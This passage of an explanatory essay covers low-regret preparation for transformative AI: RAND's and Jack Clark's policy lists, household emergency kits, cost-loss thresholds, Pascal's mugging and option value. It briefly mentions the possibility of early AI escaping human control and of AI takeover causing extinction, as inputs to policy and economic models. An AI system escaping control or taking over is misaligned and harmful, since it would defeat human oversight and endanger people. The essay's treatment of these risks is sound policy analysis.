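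Planners later applied the idea to climate adaptation, which means preparing for a changed climate instead of trying to prevent it. A water company that mends leaking pipes saves water now, and the savings become more valuable if droughts get worse. In a 2012 report on extreme weather, the IPCC recommended starting with "low-regrets" measures, which help both now and under a range of future climates.

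Writers often use the two names interchangeably, but there is a useful difference:

- A **no-regret** action has a net benefit in every scenario, like mending the pipes.
- A **low-regret** action may lose a little in some scenarios. For example, a builder who is laying a storm drain anyway might choose a wider pipe than present rainfall requires. The extra width costs little while the trench is open, but it is wasted if the rain never gets heavier.

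Few actions are no-regret in the strict sense. Economists were suspicious of the insulation argument from the start, because if insulation paid for itself, homeowners should have installed it already. Sometimes it is worth installing but isn't installed because the landlord would pay for it and the tenant would get the lower bills. In other cases, the calculation has left out a drawback, such as weeks of living with builders.

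Decision theorists also use "regret" more strictly, to mean the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the scenario that occurred. By this definition, even an action that helps in every scenario can leave some regret. For example, choosing the testing team leaves regret in a scenario where fraud investigators would have helped more.

AI policy researchers have adopted the older term "no regret." In *Planning and Preparedness*, a page about its research on the geopolitics of AGI, RAND asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies today even if no new risk appears.

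### Which AI policies RAND considers robust

In their study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on a timeline. They call the first group robust across scenarios, and it has different members for different organisations:

- Governments can build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination.
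- AI laboratories can invest in safety research and in their own capacity for evaluation.
- Research funders can pay for better forecasting methods and better measures of AI capabilities.

These investments all go into people and institutions rather than one technical design. If the present kind of AI reaches a dead end and a different kind succeeds in 2050, a government will still need officials who can examine it. There is therefore good reason to expect the investments to pay off even if the technology takes an unexpected form, which is the scenario planners most easily forget.

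The other group consists of policies that assume a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements or waiting for layoffs before retraining workers. Sarma and colleagues don't reject such policies, but they ask decision-makers to state which timeline a policy assumes and to arrange in advance to review it.

The recommendation to keep supporting domestic AI research, computing infrastructure and training whatever the forecasts is less robust than it looks. The argument for it is that research programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart. This is reasonable if the main danger is falling behind other countries. But someone who thinks early AI could escape human control would count faster research as a harm in the early-arrival scenario, so for them the policy would not pay off in every scenario. People could agree on when AI will arrive and still disagree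 about this policy, because they value the outcomes differently.

Three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, drafted most of the study, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The division of policies should be judged on its arguments, whoever drafted it, but the study's account of AI capabilities is out of date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI models knew a lot about subjects such as cybersecurity but had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. By October, AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that helps run about 70% of the world's websites. Governments and companies around the world shut down sites in response, according to Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026). What the study said about AI's part in AI research is also out of date, given METR's November report on faster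 progress at Anthropic.

These changes hardly affect which policies belong in which group, since testing expertise is useful whether AI systems are weak or strong. But they make slow investments less likely to be ready in time.

### Jack Clark's list and his doubts about it

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had drawn up a similar list a year earlier. In *Import AI 405* (2025), an issue of his newsletter from March of that year, he named four kinds of policy that he had supported because they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

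- building up independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI systems
- helping governments to monitor the economy for changes caused by AI
- investing in chip manufacturing, electricity generation and the like
- improving security at the companies that develop the most advanced AI

He called these minimal "no regret" actions. The first two pass the test easily. Companies and governments already use AI systems that need checking, and economic statistics cost little compared with the decisions that depend on them. Better security is also useful now, since the companies have secrets worth stealing.

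The third item, which combines power generation with chip manufacturing, is weaker. New power stations can run heat pumps and electric cars if AI disappoints. A chip factory has fewer other uses and may be finished too late for an early arrival. People who want AI development to slow down would also count more chips as a loss. Chip manufacturing is better described as a bet on fairly steady demand for AI than as a no-regret action.

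Clark believed that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, and he feared that it might come as early as the end of 2026 or in 2027. If so, he thought his four policies would "almost certainly not" be enough.

He went on to describe three stronger measures that people might regret if arrival turned out to be late:

- Much stricter security at AI laboratories would reduce the risk of hacking and of betrayal by insiders. It would also make life unpleasant for the staff and slow their work, and after a few years the laboratories might abandon it.
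- Compulsory testing by outsiders before a company releases a model would add delay and could provoke a political backlash. Clark thought the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, had given a foretaste of this.
- Publicising or demonstrating specific misuses of AI might get politicians' attention. If the harms then failed to appear, people would take later warnings less seriously, and in the meantime the publicity might give somebody the idea.

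Clark raised strict measures because he thought the comfortable policies might fail. He spent most of this passage on the costs of those measures but left open whether to adopt them. Anyone who accepts the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues has to answer that question now.

### Emergency supplies at home

Households can make low-regret preparations too. On 22 October 2026 the British government launched a three-year campaign called Be Ready. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), advises people to prepare for three days of disruption. The French, Irish and Dutch governments give the same advice.

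The *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) includes three litres of drinking water per person per day, food that needs no cooking or refrigeration, a torch, blankets, a battery or wind-up radio, a charged power bank, medicines and some cash. People can add an item or two on each shopping trip and should check expiry dates every six months. Some steps are free, such as joining the Priority Services Register, which gas, water and electricity companies use to identify customers who may need extra help.

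This advice makes a good example because none of it mentions transformative AI. *Be ready for emergencies*, the campaign's main guidance, notes that many of the steps help in several types of emergency. The supplies would be useful if AI-assisted attackers disabled card payments, but also after an ordinary storm. *Maybe prepping isn't as extreme as it sounds*, Pratt and Turner's article for the consumer group Which?, lists some recent events in which they would have been useful. Thousands of people in England lost electricity in January 2026, households in Tunbridge Wells regularly go without water, and in May 2025 a cyberattack left a major supermarket supplier unable to restock shops.

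The cost is small for most people. In *Should you have an emergency kit?*, another Which? article, Stannard suggests spending an extra £5 on long-life food at each shop, which would come to £25 after five weeks. Many households have less than that to buy. In *Government wants us to prepare for emergencies*, Willis reported in May 2024 on a poll in which just over 40% of people lacked three days' supplies of food and water, so more than half already had them.

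The Cabinet Office's announcement gives no figures for costs or benefits, but a rough calculation shows why the kit is worth having in every scenario. Suppose one person's supplies cost £25. If they eat the food before it expires and replace it, the yearly cost is perhaps £5, mostly for waste and the odd battery. If there is a 5% chance each year of a disruption that requires the kit, it has to be worth £100 when it is needed (£5 divided by 0.05). Many people would pay that to have food, light and clean water for three days. If AI made serious disruptions four times as likely, the kit would only have to be worth £25.

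A generator is much harder to justify. Central Bedfordshire Council lists generators, satellite phones and solar panels with batteries as further options, but warns that they are likely to cost more and may need installation and regular servicing. Suppose a generator costs £600, lasts ten years and needs £40 of servicing and fuel a year, for a total of £100 a year. With the same 5% chance of being needed in a given year, it has to be worth £2,000 each time it is needed. Even at 20%, it has to be worth £500. Most households would do better to spend the money on something else, but a generator may well be worth buying for someone who depends on an electric breathing machine.

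Dan Jarvis, the security minister, says that households that can look after themselves for a few days also free the emergency services to help those who can't. This benefit to others doesn't appear in a calculation for one household, and it strengthens the government's case for giving the advice.

### How the label misleads

The most common mistake is to overlook what people give up to prepare. In the *Big Issue* article *How can you buy food to prepare for a crisis*, McRae (2026) points out that the people most at risk in an emergency are also the least able to prepare for one. A family that uses a food bank can't put £5 of tins aside without missing part of a meal this week, so an emergency kit that is an easy choice for others is a real sacrifice for them.

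The government can partly answer this criticism, because it designed the campaign with charities that work with food bank users, kept many of the steps free, and addressed the advice to "those who can follow" it. The checklist also encourages people with spare items to donate them. But joining a register doesn't provide food, and McRae reports that many food banks are already struggling to supply people from week to week. Whether an action is low-regret depends on the person or organisation taking it, so the third step of the test has to use their own alternatives.

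The same applies to skills. A government that hires twenty of the country's best AI engineers to test systems pays their salaries, but it also loses the work they would have done elsewhere. If they would have been making hospital software safer, the budget leaves out a large part of what is given up to staff the testing team.

Small costs also add up. Forty projects the size of the agency's testing team would cost £160 million, four times as much as the payments system that failed. This happens at home too. After the essentials, Stannard's article suggests ten "nice-to-haves", including a portable power station, waterproof clothing, a tool kit, local maps and a whistle. Each is easy to justify, but a household that bought everything would spend far more than £25 a person.

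The benefits of these actions overlap, so their total is less than the sum of their separate benefits. Someone with a torch and a charged power bank gains less from a portable power station than someone with neither, and a second team of testers would examine many of the same systems as the first. Planners can account for this by setting a total budget, ranking the actions, and judging each one by what it adds to those already chosen. Some actions that are worth taking on their own will not be worth adding to the others.

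More seriously, an action can help in every scenario and hardly matter in the worst one. If a badly handled early arrival would do £2 billion of damage to the people the agency serves, the testing team would prevent £12 million of it before costs, or 0.6%. Three days of food would do little for a household if payments failed for three months. An action passes the test if it never does badly, even if it does little in a disaster.

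This was Clark's worry, and Sarma and colleagues share it. They say most of their own research agenda will not matter under the shortest timelines, because events will overtake the institutions it is meant to build. They still think the work is worth starting, since neglecting it could be far worse than doing it unnecessarily, and they advise doing the quickest parts first. That is sensible, and some low-regret actions also make stronger ones possible. For example, a government can't enforce compulsory testing without people who know how to test. But an organisation that has finished its low-regret list may feel prepared when it has dealt only with the easy scenarios. It still has to decide whether to fund anything that would matter in the hard one.

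Finally, people can use the label to sell projects they already wanted. Sarma and colleagues urge governments and charities to increase support for organisations that evaluate AI, and name RAND as one. Clark's company needs large quantities of chips and electricity. Which? earns a commission when readers buy through the links in its emergency kit article. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and people who work on a problem are often the first to see what it needs. But the interests are a reason to ask these people in which scenario their project does worst, and by how much.

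The age of a proposal proves little by itself, because a low-regret action has uses that don't depend on transformative AI and so has probably been proposed before. The reason it wasn't funded matters more. If officials rejected it because its ordinary benefits didn't cover its cost, and they were right, it loses money in the scenario where transformative AI never arrives. Its supporters may still have a case, but they have to show that the loss is small or that early arrival is likely enough to justify it.

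## When costly preparation is worth its price

A preparation that fails the low-regret test, like the standby payments system, may still be worth making if early arrival is likely enough. A rough estimate of that chance is often sufficient, because the decision depends only on whether the chance is above a threshold.

### The basic rule

Four numbers determine the threshold:

- p, the chance that the technology arrives during the preparation's useful life
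- L, the loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared
- r, the share of that loss that the preparation prevents
- C, the cost of the preparation

Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, the loss multiplied by its probability. Preparing costs C whatever happens and still leaves part of the loss, so its expected cost is C + p × L × (1 − r). Preparing is therefore cheaper when

p × L × r > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C ÷ (L × r).

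Weather forecasters have used a simpler version of this rule for about a century. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. The paper considers someone who will lose money if an event such as ice on a road occurs, but who can pay to prevent the loss. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so it should be taken whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. That threshold assumes the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold would be 20%.

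People often choose too high a value for p because they use the chance that the technology will ever arrive. A programme that takes two years to build and is obsolete after seven helps only if the technology arrives between years two and seven. With a 12-year median and a constant hazard rate, the chance of that is about 22%.

### An agency with three choices

Suppose a public agency pays pensions and benefits, and an AI-driven disruption could stop its software. If the agency is unprepared, the disruption will cost it £100 million. A core programme of offline records and training in manual payments costs £4 million and prevents 30% of the loss. Full preparation, which adds a separate payment system, costs £20 million and prevents 80%.

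| Choice | Expected cost | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100p | 20 | 50 |
| Core programme | 4 + 70p | 18 | 39 |
| Full preparation | 20 + 20p | 24 | 30 |

Doing nothing has an expected cost of 100p and the core programme 4 + 70p, so the core programme is cheaper once p exceeds about 0.13. It remains the best choice until p reaches 0.32, above which full preparation is cheaper.

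An agency should compare full preparation with the core programme as well as with doing nothing. Full preparation beats doing nothing once p passes 0.25, so an agency that considered only those two options would buy it at p = 0.28, for an expected cost of 25.6. The core programme would have had an expected cost of 23.6. Going from the core programme to full preparation costs another 16 and prevents another 50 of loss, so it is worth paying for only if p is above 16 ÷ 50, or 0.32.

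If transformative AI were sure to bring the disruption, the core programme would be the better choice at Toby Ord's 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. Averaging his forecast with the early ones gives 55%, and at that chance full preparation would be better, with an expected cost of 31 against 42.5 for the core. The dispute about timelines therefore matters to this agency. A disagreement between 35% and 90% would not, because full preparation would be the better choice at either figure.

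### Why the share prevented is often the weakest estimate

Suppliers can quote a price for C, and past cyberattacks and power cuts give some idea of L. Surveys and forecasts provide estimates of p, even if they disagree. But estimating r means comparing a future in which the agency prepares with one in which it doesn't, and only one of them will happen, so even after a disruption nobody will know for certain how much worse it would have been without preparation.

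Ordinary forecasts are little help in deciding whether preparation is worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They think this is one reason governments have made little use of forecasts, and they want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how AI capabilities would develop under a different investment policy.

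Estimates of r also tend to be too high, because the people who design a preparation usually assume that they will finish it on time, that the disruption will take the form they planned for, and that everyone will do as instructed. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* drops the last assumption by adding to the cost-loss model the share of people who act on a warning. The rest remain exposed to the whole loss. Suppose the agency's manual procedures would prevent 60% of the loss if every office followed them. Then r is 30% if half the offices follow them and 20% if only a third do, though the agency has still paid for all the training.

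The same problem affects the best-known attempt to apply this kind of calculation to AI, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per head. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. This amount corresponds to p × L, and Jones says it still has to be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending.

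He has to assume how effective the spending would be. In his main case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation places no value on future generations.

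Jones then changes the assumptions one at a time. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of output. If spending a year's output would remove only 20% of the removable risk, it falls to 7.2%. By his formula, it reaches zero when that figure is about 15%. He also runs 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of output and is at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs, but in the other third it is almost always zero.

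Jones concludes that we are very likely spending too little on AI safety. His figures for the value of life do justify a large budget if spending reduces the risk effectively. But his simulations treat nearly every level of effectiveness from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so in the average run, spending a year's output removes about half of the removable risk. He has no evidence from actual safety projects for that figure. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to make AI safer by spending more could accept his estimate of the risk and still choose a much smaller budget.

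### The asymmetry argument

Many people who want heavy spending on AI risk argue that being unprepared would be far worse than being over-prepared, so decision-makers should plan for early arrival. Sarma and colleagues give the case for and against this argument. In its favour, if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, the only apparent downside of preparing is that a country trained its experts and built its monitoring systems early.

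Hasty rules could do harm by stopping people from using today's AI tools to defend themselves, or by holding back open-source developers and leaving power with a few laboratories. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument for costly preparation can justify "almost any level of precautionary spending" if taken to extremes.

The asymmetry argument can justify so much because it shows only that L is greater than C. In the agency's case, the loss is five times the cost of full preparation. But at p = 0.2, full preparation has an expected cost of 24, compared with 20 for doing nothing, so following the argument would leave the agency worse off on average.

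If r is low, full preparation may not be worth its price, however likely the disruption is. For example, if full preparation prevented only 40% of the loss, its expected cost would be 20 + 60p. That is higher than the cost of the core programme even when p is 1, so the agency should never buy full preparation in that case.

The argument also fails if it leaves out what else the money could do. Suppose every million pounds the agency spends on preparation would otherwise produce £1.5 million of benefit in its ordinary services. The true costs of the two programmes are then 6 and 30, so the core programme is worth buying only above p = 0.2, and full preparation only above p = 0.48.

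Some preparations also do harm. For example, full preparation might require the agency to freeze all new software, which would make its services worse by 10 if no disruption comes. The expected cost of full preparation would then rise to 30 + 10p, and full preparation would be better than the core programme only if p were above 0.43.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Growiec and Prettner make an asymmetry argument with very large numbers. They calculate what a planner who wants the best for humanity would give up to avoid extinction. To avoid a 10% chance of extinction when AI takes over, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, for ever. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But the calculation assumes that the risk is removed completely (r is 100%), which no real research programme offers. The 87.5% is the most that perfect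 protection could be worth, and a programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth far less.

The asymmetry argument is sound for cheap measures that work reasonably well. Sarma and colleagues use it when they advise governments to base security policy on the earliest plausible dates. They argue that governments would lose little by building the means to test AI systems sooner than needed, compared with being unprepared for a dangerous capability. If a testing programme costs 1 and would prevent 10% of a loss of 100, it is worth buying whenever the probability of that loss is above 10%.

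### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The rule gives strange results when p is tiny and L is enormous. A large enough loss can justify any preparation, however expensive it is and however unlikely the disaster. Suppose a consultant tells the agency that a £20 million project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a future containing a million trillion lives. The expected benefit is a million lives at £20 each, which is far cheaper than most ways of saving lives. If a sceptic replies that the chance is a thousand times smaller, the consultant can get the same result by saying that the future might contain a thousand times more lives.

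The oldest argument of this kind is Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. Many philosophers attribute this odd conclusion to the infinite reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, showed in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) that finite rewards can lead to the same kind of conclusion.

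In philosopher Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a magical reward the next day. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal estimates a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, compared with one for the money, so Pascal gives him the wallet.

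Bigger promises may be less believable, but Yudkowsky worried that the size of a promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. When the mugger in Bostrom's story is still offering money, Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000. Promises can grow far faster than that. In one mathematical notation, a 3, two arrows and another 3 mean about 7.6 trillion. With a third arrow, the number becomes a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. It is hard to see why adding one symbol should make the claim so much less likely to be true.

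Refusing to pay the mugger also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and its holder dies that night.

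Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices has to accept one of three unattractive results. It can be reckless and trade a sure good for an almost hopeless chance of something vast. It can be timid and sometimes refuse an enormously larger prize because of a slight drop in probability. Or it can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They discuss several ways to avoid recklessness:

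- One is to put a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point extra happy years add almost nothing. But the value of helping people then depends on how close the universe already is to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could be trivial because wonderful things once happened in remote galaxies.
- Risk aversion, a preference for sure things, works only if it is extreme. Under one leading theory, even extreme risk aversion is not enough without a ceiling as well.
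- Ignoring every outcome below some small probability runs into the problem that probabilities depend on how finely we describe outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of countless slightly different decades, each very unlikely, so the rule could tell someone to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repaired version, which ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but they think it is still far too timid.

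Some philosophers therefore accept recklessness, which they usually call fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives are worse. People who reject fanaticism may, for instance, have to make judgements they know they would abandon if they learned more. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of these arguments work only against the weaker moderate views, and that the others also raise problems for fanatics.

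In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, an unrevised draft, Kaczmarek proposes instead that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, but not ones that are merely improbable. He compares the mugger with a warlord who asks for some pocket change and promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Both prizes are very unlikely, but most people would pay the warlord and ignore the mugger. Kaczmarek explains this by arguing that snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our picture of the world, while the mugger's magic from another dimension would force us to abandon that picture.

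His first version of the rule could let someone treat an outcome as certain even if the only theory supporting it had a 2% chance of being true. He therefore redefined an outlandish event as one that happens only under theories we scarcely believe. This change makes the rule depend on small probabilities again, and people will disagree about which theories deserve some belief. But it matches how sensible people treat muggers, and it doesn't require them to ignore every long shot.

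None of this is a reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people sometimes apply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever its probability. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the same forum, says that we routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. Ord's estimate of a 20% chance of arrival within five years is 200,000 times as high.

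The tiny probability may be in r instead. Someone can show that a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and then ask for money for a project that has one chance in a billion of preventing it. The 5% makes the request sound reasonable, but the case for the project still depends on multiplying a minute chance by a huge loss. It helps to compare the project with others that address the same disaster, because they all have the same L, however large, and the best is the one that removes the most risk per pound.

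### Finding the input that changes the decision

Since every input is uncertain, the agency should find out how wrong each one would have to be to change its decision. At p = 0.2 the core programme is the best choice, and the table shows how far each input can move on its own before another choice becomes better.

| Input | Agency's estimate | Core programme stays best if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disruption | 0.20 | between 0.13 and 0.32 |
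| Loss if unprepared | 100 | between 67 and 160 |
| Share prevented by core programme | 30% | above 20% |
| Share prevented by full preparation | 80% | anything up to 100% |
| Cost of core programme | 4 | below 6 |
| Cost of full preparation | 20 | above 14 |

The agency does not need to settle how well full preparation works, because even perfect protection would cost 20, more than the core programme's expected 18. At p = 0.5 its effectiveness does matter, because full preparation is then the best choice only if it prevents more than 62% of the loss.

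Changing one input at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. The core programme is still best if p is really 0.16, and also if the share it prevents is really 24%. But if both are true, its expected cost is 16.16, compared with 16 for doing nothing. The agency should therefore also test a few combinations of unfavourable values, especially for estimates that came from the same optimistic person.

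A better forecast of AI's arrival date wouldn't settle how much risk is worth accepting for its benefits. Growiec and Prettner also ask how large a risk of immediate extinction their planner would accept for AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption stops adding to well-being, which they measure with a single number. At 1.5, the value they use, the planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28%. At 1, the planner accepts about 45%. Wealth can raise well-being without limit unless the number is above 1. Most of the estimates they cite are above 1, but those come from individuals' choices about their own lives, and Growiec and Prettner say it is unclear how far they apply to the survival of humanity.

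Testing inputs in this way also shows when the agency should pay for a better forecast. A forecast is worth buying only if it might change what the agency does. Suppose a study would move the agency's estimate from 0.2 to either 0.15 or 0.3. The core programme is best in both cases, so even a perfectly accurate study would be worth nothing for this decision.

Suppose that a more ambitious study has a 1 in 4 chance of raising the estimate to 0.5 and a 3 in 4 chance of lowering it to 0.1. In the first case the agency would buy full preparation, at an expected cost of 30, and in the second it would do nothing, at an expected cost of 10. The average expected cost is 15, compared with 18 without the study. The agency should therefore pay up to 3 for the study, provided the results arrive before it has to choose. These figures assume that the agency chooses only once and cannot upgrade after a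 warning.

The value of any forecast is also limited. If the agency knew whether the disruption was coming, it would pay for full preparation only when needed, at a total cost of 40 including the remaining loss. With a 1 in 5 chance of disruption, that cost averages 8, so even a perfect forecast would save only 10 on average.

The limit is highest, at 13.6, when p is 0.32, the point at which the agency is undecided between the core programme and full preparation. Weather forecasters have a similar result for the simpler choice between acting and not acting. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, a forecast is most valuable to users whose cost of acting, as a share of the loss, equals the event's usual probability. Without a forecast, these users would find it hardest to decide.

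Sarma and colleagues defend spending on forecasting partly because governments can use it to decide when to reconsider policies that depend on a timeline. That is a good reason for a government whose policies are near a threshold, but for many organisations it may be cheaper to learn more about r. Suppose the agency thinks its core programme is equally likely to prevent 50% or 10% of the loss. It could hold a drill in which offices try to make payments by hand for a day. If the drill revealed the true figure, the agency could drop the programme if that figure was 10%, and its expected cost would fall from £18 million to £17 million. The drill would therefore be worth up to £1 million, and it would probably cost much less.

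## Waiting for evidence and deciding when to act

In its calculations so far, the agency assumed that it would choose once and could not change course after a warning. In practice, it could buy the core programme now, watch how AI develops, and pay for full preparation later if the signs get worse. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to decide later, with more information.

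### Where the idea comes from

The idea grew out of work on irreversible choices. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered developments that would permanently destroy a natural area. They showed that people who expect to learn more about what they might destroy should develop less now than average costs and benefits would suggest, even if they are not risk-averse. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis of investment decisions the same year.

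Suppose a government can dam a valley. The dam is equally likely to bring a net gain of 20 or, if the valley contains something precious, a net loss of 12, so building now is worth 4 on average. A survey would show within a year whether the valley contains anything precious, but a year's delay would cost 2 in lost electricity. A government that waits will build only if the survey finds nothing precious, for a gain of 20 minus 2, or 18. Since the chance of that is one half, waiting is worth 9 on average, 5 more than building now.

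According to the OECD, the argument for waiting depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn. If the government could remove the dam at no cost, it could build before seeing the survey. If no survey were coming, the government would lose electricity by waiting and learn nothing.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that can invest at any time has a valuable option to wait, which it gives up when it invests. It should therefore invest only when the project is worth enough more than its cost to make up for losing that option. In the standard model, with an interest rate of 10% and a project whose value grows by an average of 2.5% a year, the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.9 times its cost if the value typically fluctuates by 20% a year, or 2.9 times if it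 fluctuates by 40%.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the book's option value was related to the older one, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the exact relation. The older measure is what learning adds once the government has decided to leave the valley alone for now. A government that waited a year and learned nothing would build for an average gain of 2, so learning adds 7. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net advantage of waiting over building now, which is 5. The difference of 2 is the average gain lost by delaying a year.

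Under this theory, the better choice is the one that leaves more possibilities open, which may be a modest purchase now rather than a delay. An agency has reason to wait because it can't recover money spent on a payment system, but it also has reason to act early because it can't undo a disruption that catches it unprepared.

### A warning that comes in time

The agency's core programme costs £4 million and would reduce the possible loss from a disruption from £100 million to £70 million. Full preparation costs £20 million and would reduce the loss to £20 million. Suppose the agency can upgrade from the core programme to full preparation for another £16 million after a warning. If a disruption is coming, the warning arrives in time with probability q. Without the core programme, the agency would not have time to build anything after a warning, because it would have no offline records or trained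 staff to start from.

A timely warning costs the agency 16 and reduces its loss from 70 to 20, a saving of 34. The expected cost of buying the core and watching for a warning is therefore

4 + p(70 − 34q)

At p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, this is 25.4, compared with 30 for full preparation now and 39 for the core without an upgrade. At p = 0.5, the core is the better choice whenever q is above 0.53.

The upgrade also means the agency can choose well with a less precise estimate of p. When the agency could choose only once, the core was best for values of p between 0.13 and 0.32. With an upgrade available and q at 0.8, it is best from 0.07 to 0.70. At 55%, the average of Toby Ord's forecast and the early ones, the core now costs 27.5, compared with 31 for full preparation. Only an agency that largely accepts the early forecasters' 90% should still pay for everything at once.

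Warnings don't help an agency that waits with nothing in place, because it can't act on them. At p = 0.5 its expected cost is 50, however good the warnings are. At these figures, the right to upgrade is worth 13.6 (0.5 × 0.8 × 34), more than three times the cost of the core programme that creates it.

### False alarms

Warnings can also be wrong. If there is a 30% chance of an alarm when no disruption is coming, the agency will sometimes spend 16 on an upgrade it doesn't need. At p = 0.5 this adds 2.4 to the expected cost of the core, raising it to 27.8. That is still less than 30, but q now has to exceed 0.67, instead of 0.53, for the cost to stay below 30.

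The agency also should not act on every warning. The upgrade is worth buying only if the chance of disruption after the warning is above 32%, the same threshold as before. An agency that starts at 50% should raise its estimate to 73% when the alarm sounds, so it should upgrade. One that starts at 10% should raise its estimate only to 23%, so it should not upgrade. It would make the same choice without the alarm, so the alarm has no value to it.

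Officials can usually get earlier warnings by acting on weaker signs, but then they get more false alarms. The table gives the expected cost of the core with three invented alarm systems.

| Agency acts on | Timely warning if disruption is coming | False alarm if it isn't | Cost at p = 0.2 | Cost at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 50% | 10% | 15.9 | 31.3 |
| Moderate signs | 80% | 30% | 16.4 | 27.8 |
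| Weak signs | 95% | 70% | 20.5 | 28.5 |

The agency should wait for strong signs if p = 0.2, but act on moderate signs if p = 0.5, where waiting for strong ones is worse than paying 30 for full preparation today. For each extra percentage point of timely warning, it should accept about two extra points of false alarms at p = 0.5, but only about half a point at p = 0.2. People who disagree about timelines will therefore also disagree about how sensitive an alarm should be, even if they agree on everything else.

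These costs do not include lost trust. Staff who have experienced two false alarms may ignore a third alarm. Some false alarms also become public failures. In 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a flu pandemic that never came.

### Waiting or running a small trial

An organisation can also spend money to gather evidence instead of waiting for it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices for a company considering AI: adopting it fully now, waiting a year, or running a small trial before deciding. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that the subject could affect the firm's investments. The paper has no data on real companies, but its algebra is also useful for preparation.

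In the model, a year of AI use is worth A × k × m, where A is the importance of the work, k is the organisation's skill at using AI, and m is the quality of the AI on the market. Setting the system up costs I, which the organisation can't get back. An organisation that waits will get better AI, but its skill improves only through practice.

A company that commits now earns something in the first year and gains skill from daily use, but it captures only a share of later improvements because it has built its system around today's AI. A company that waits can look at next year's m and go ahead only if A × k × m exceeds I. A trial earns nothing, but it raises k before the company makes the same decision.

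Some small numbers show how this works. Let A be 1, k be 0.8, I be 2 and today's m be 1. A year of full use raises k to 1.0, and a trial raises it to 1.2. A system built now captures 20% of next year's improvement. Ignoring interest, the three choices are worth:

| Quality of AI next year (equal chances) | Full use now | Wait | Trial, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or 3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
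| 1 or 3.5 (same average, more uncertain) | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 or 3.5 (faster progress) | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

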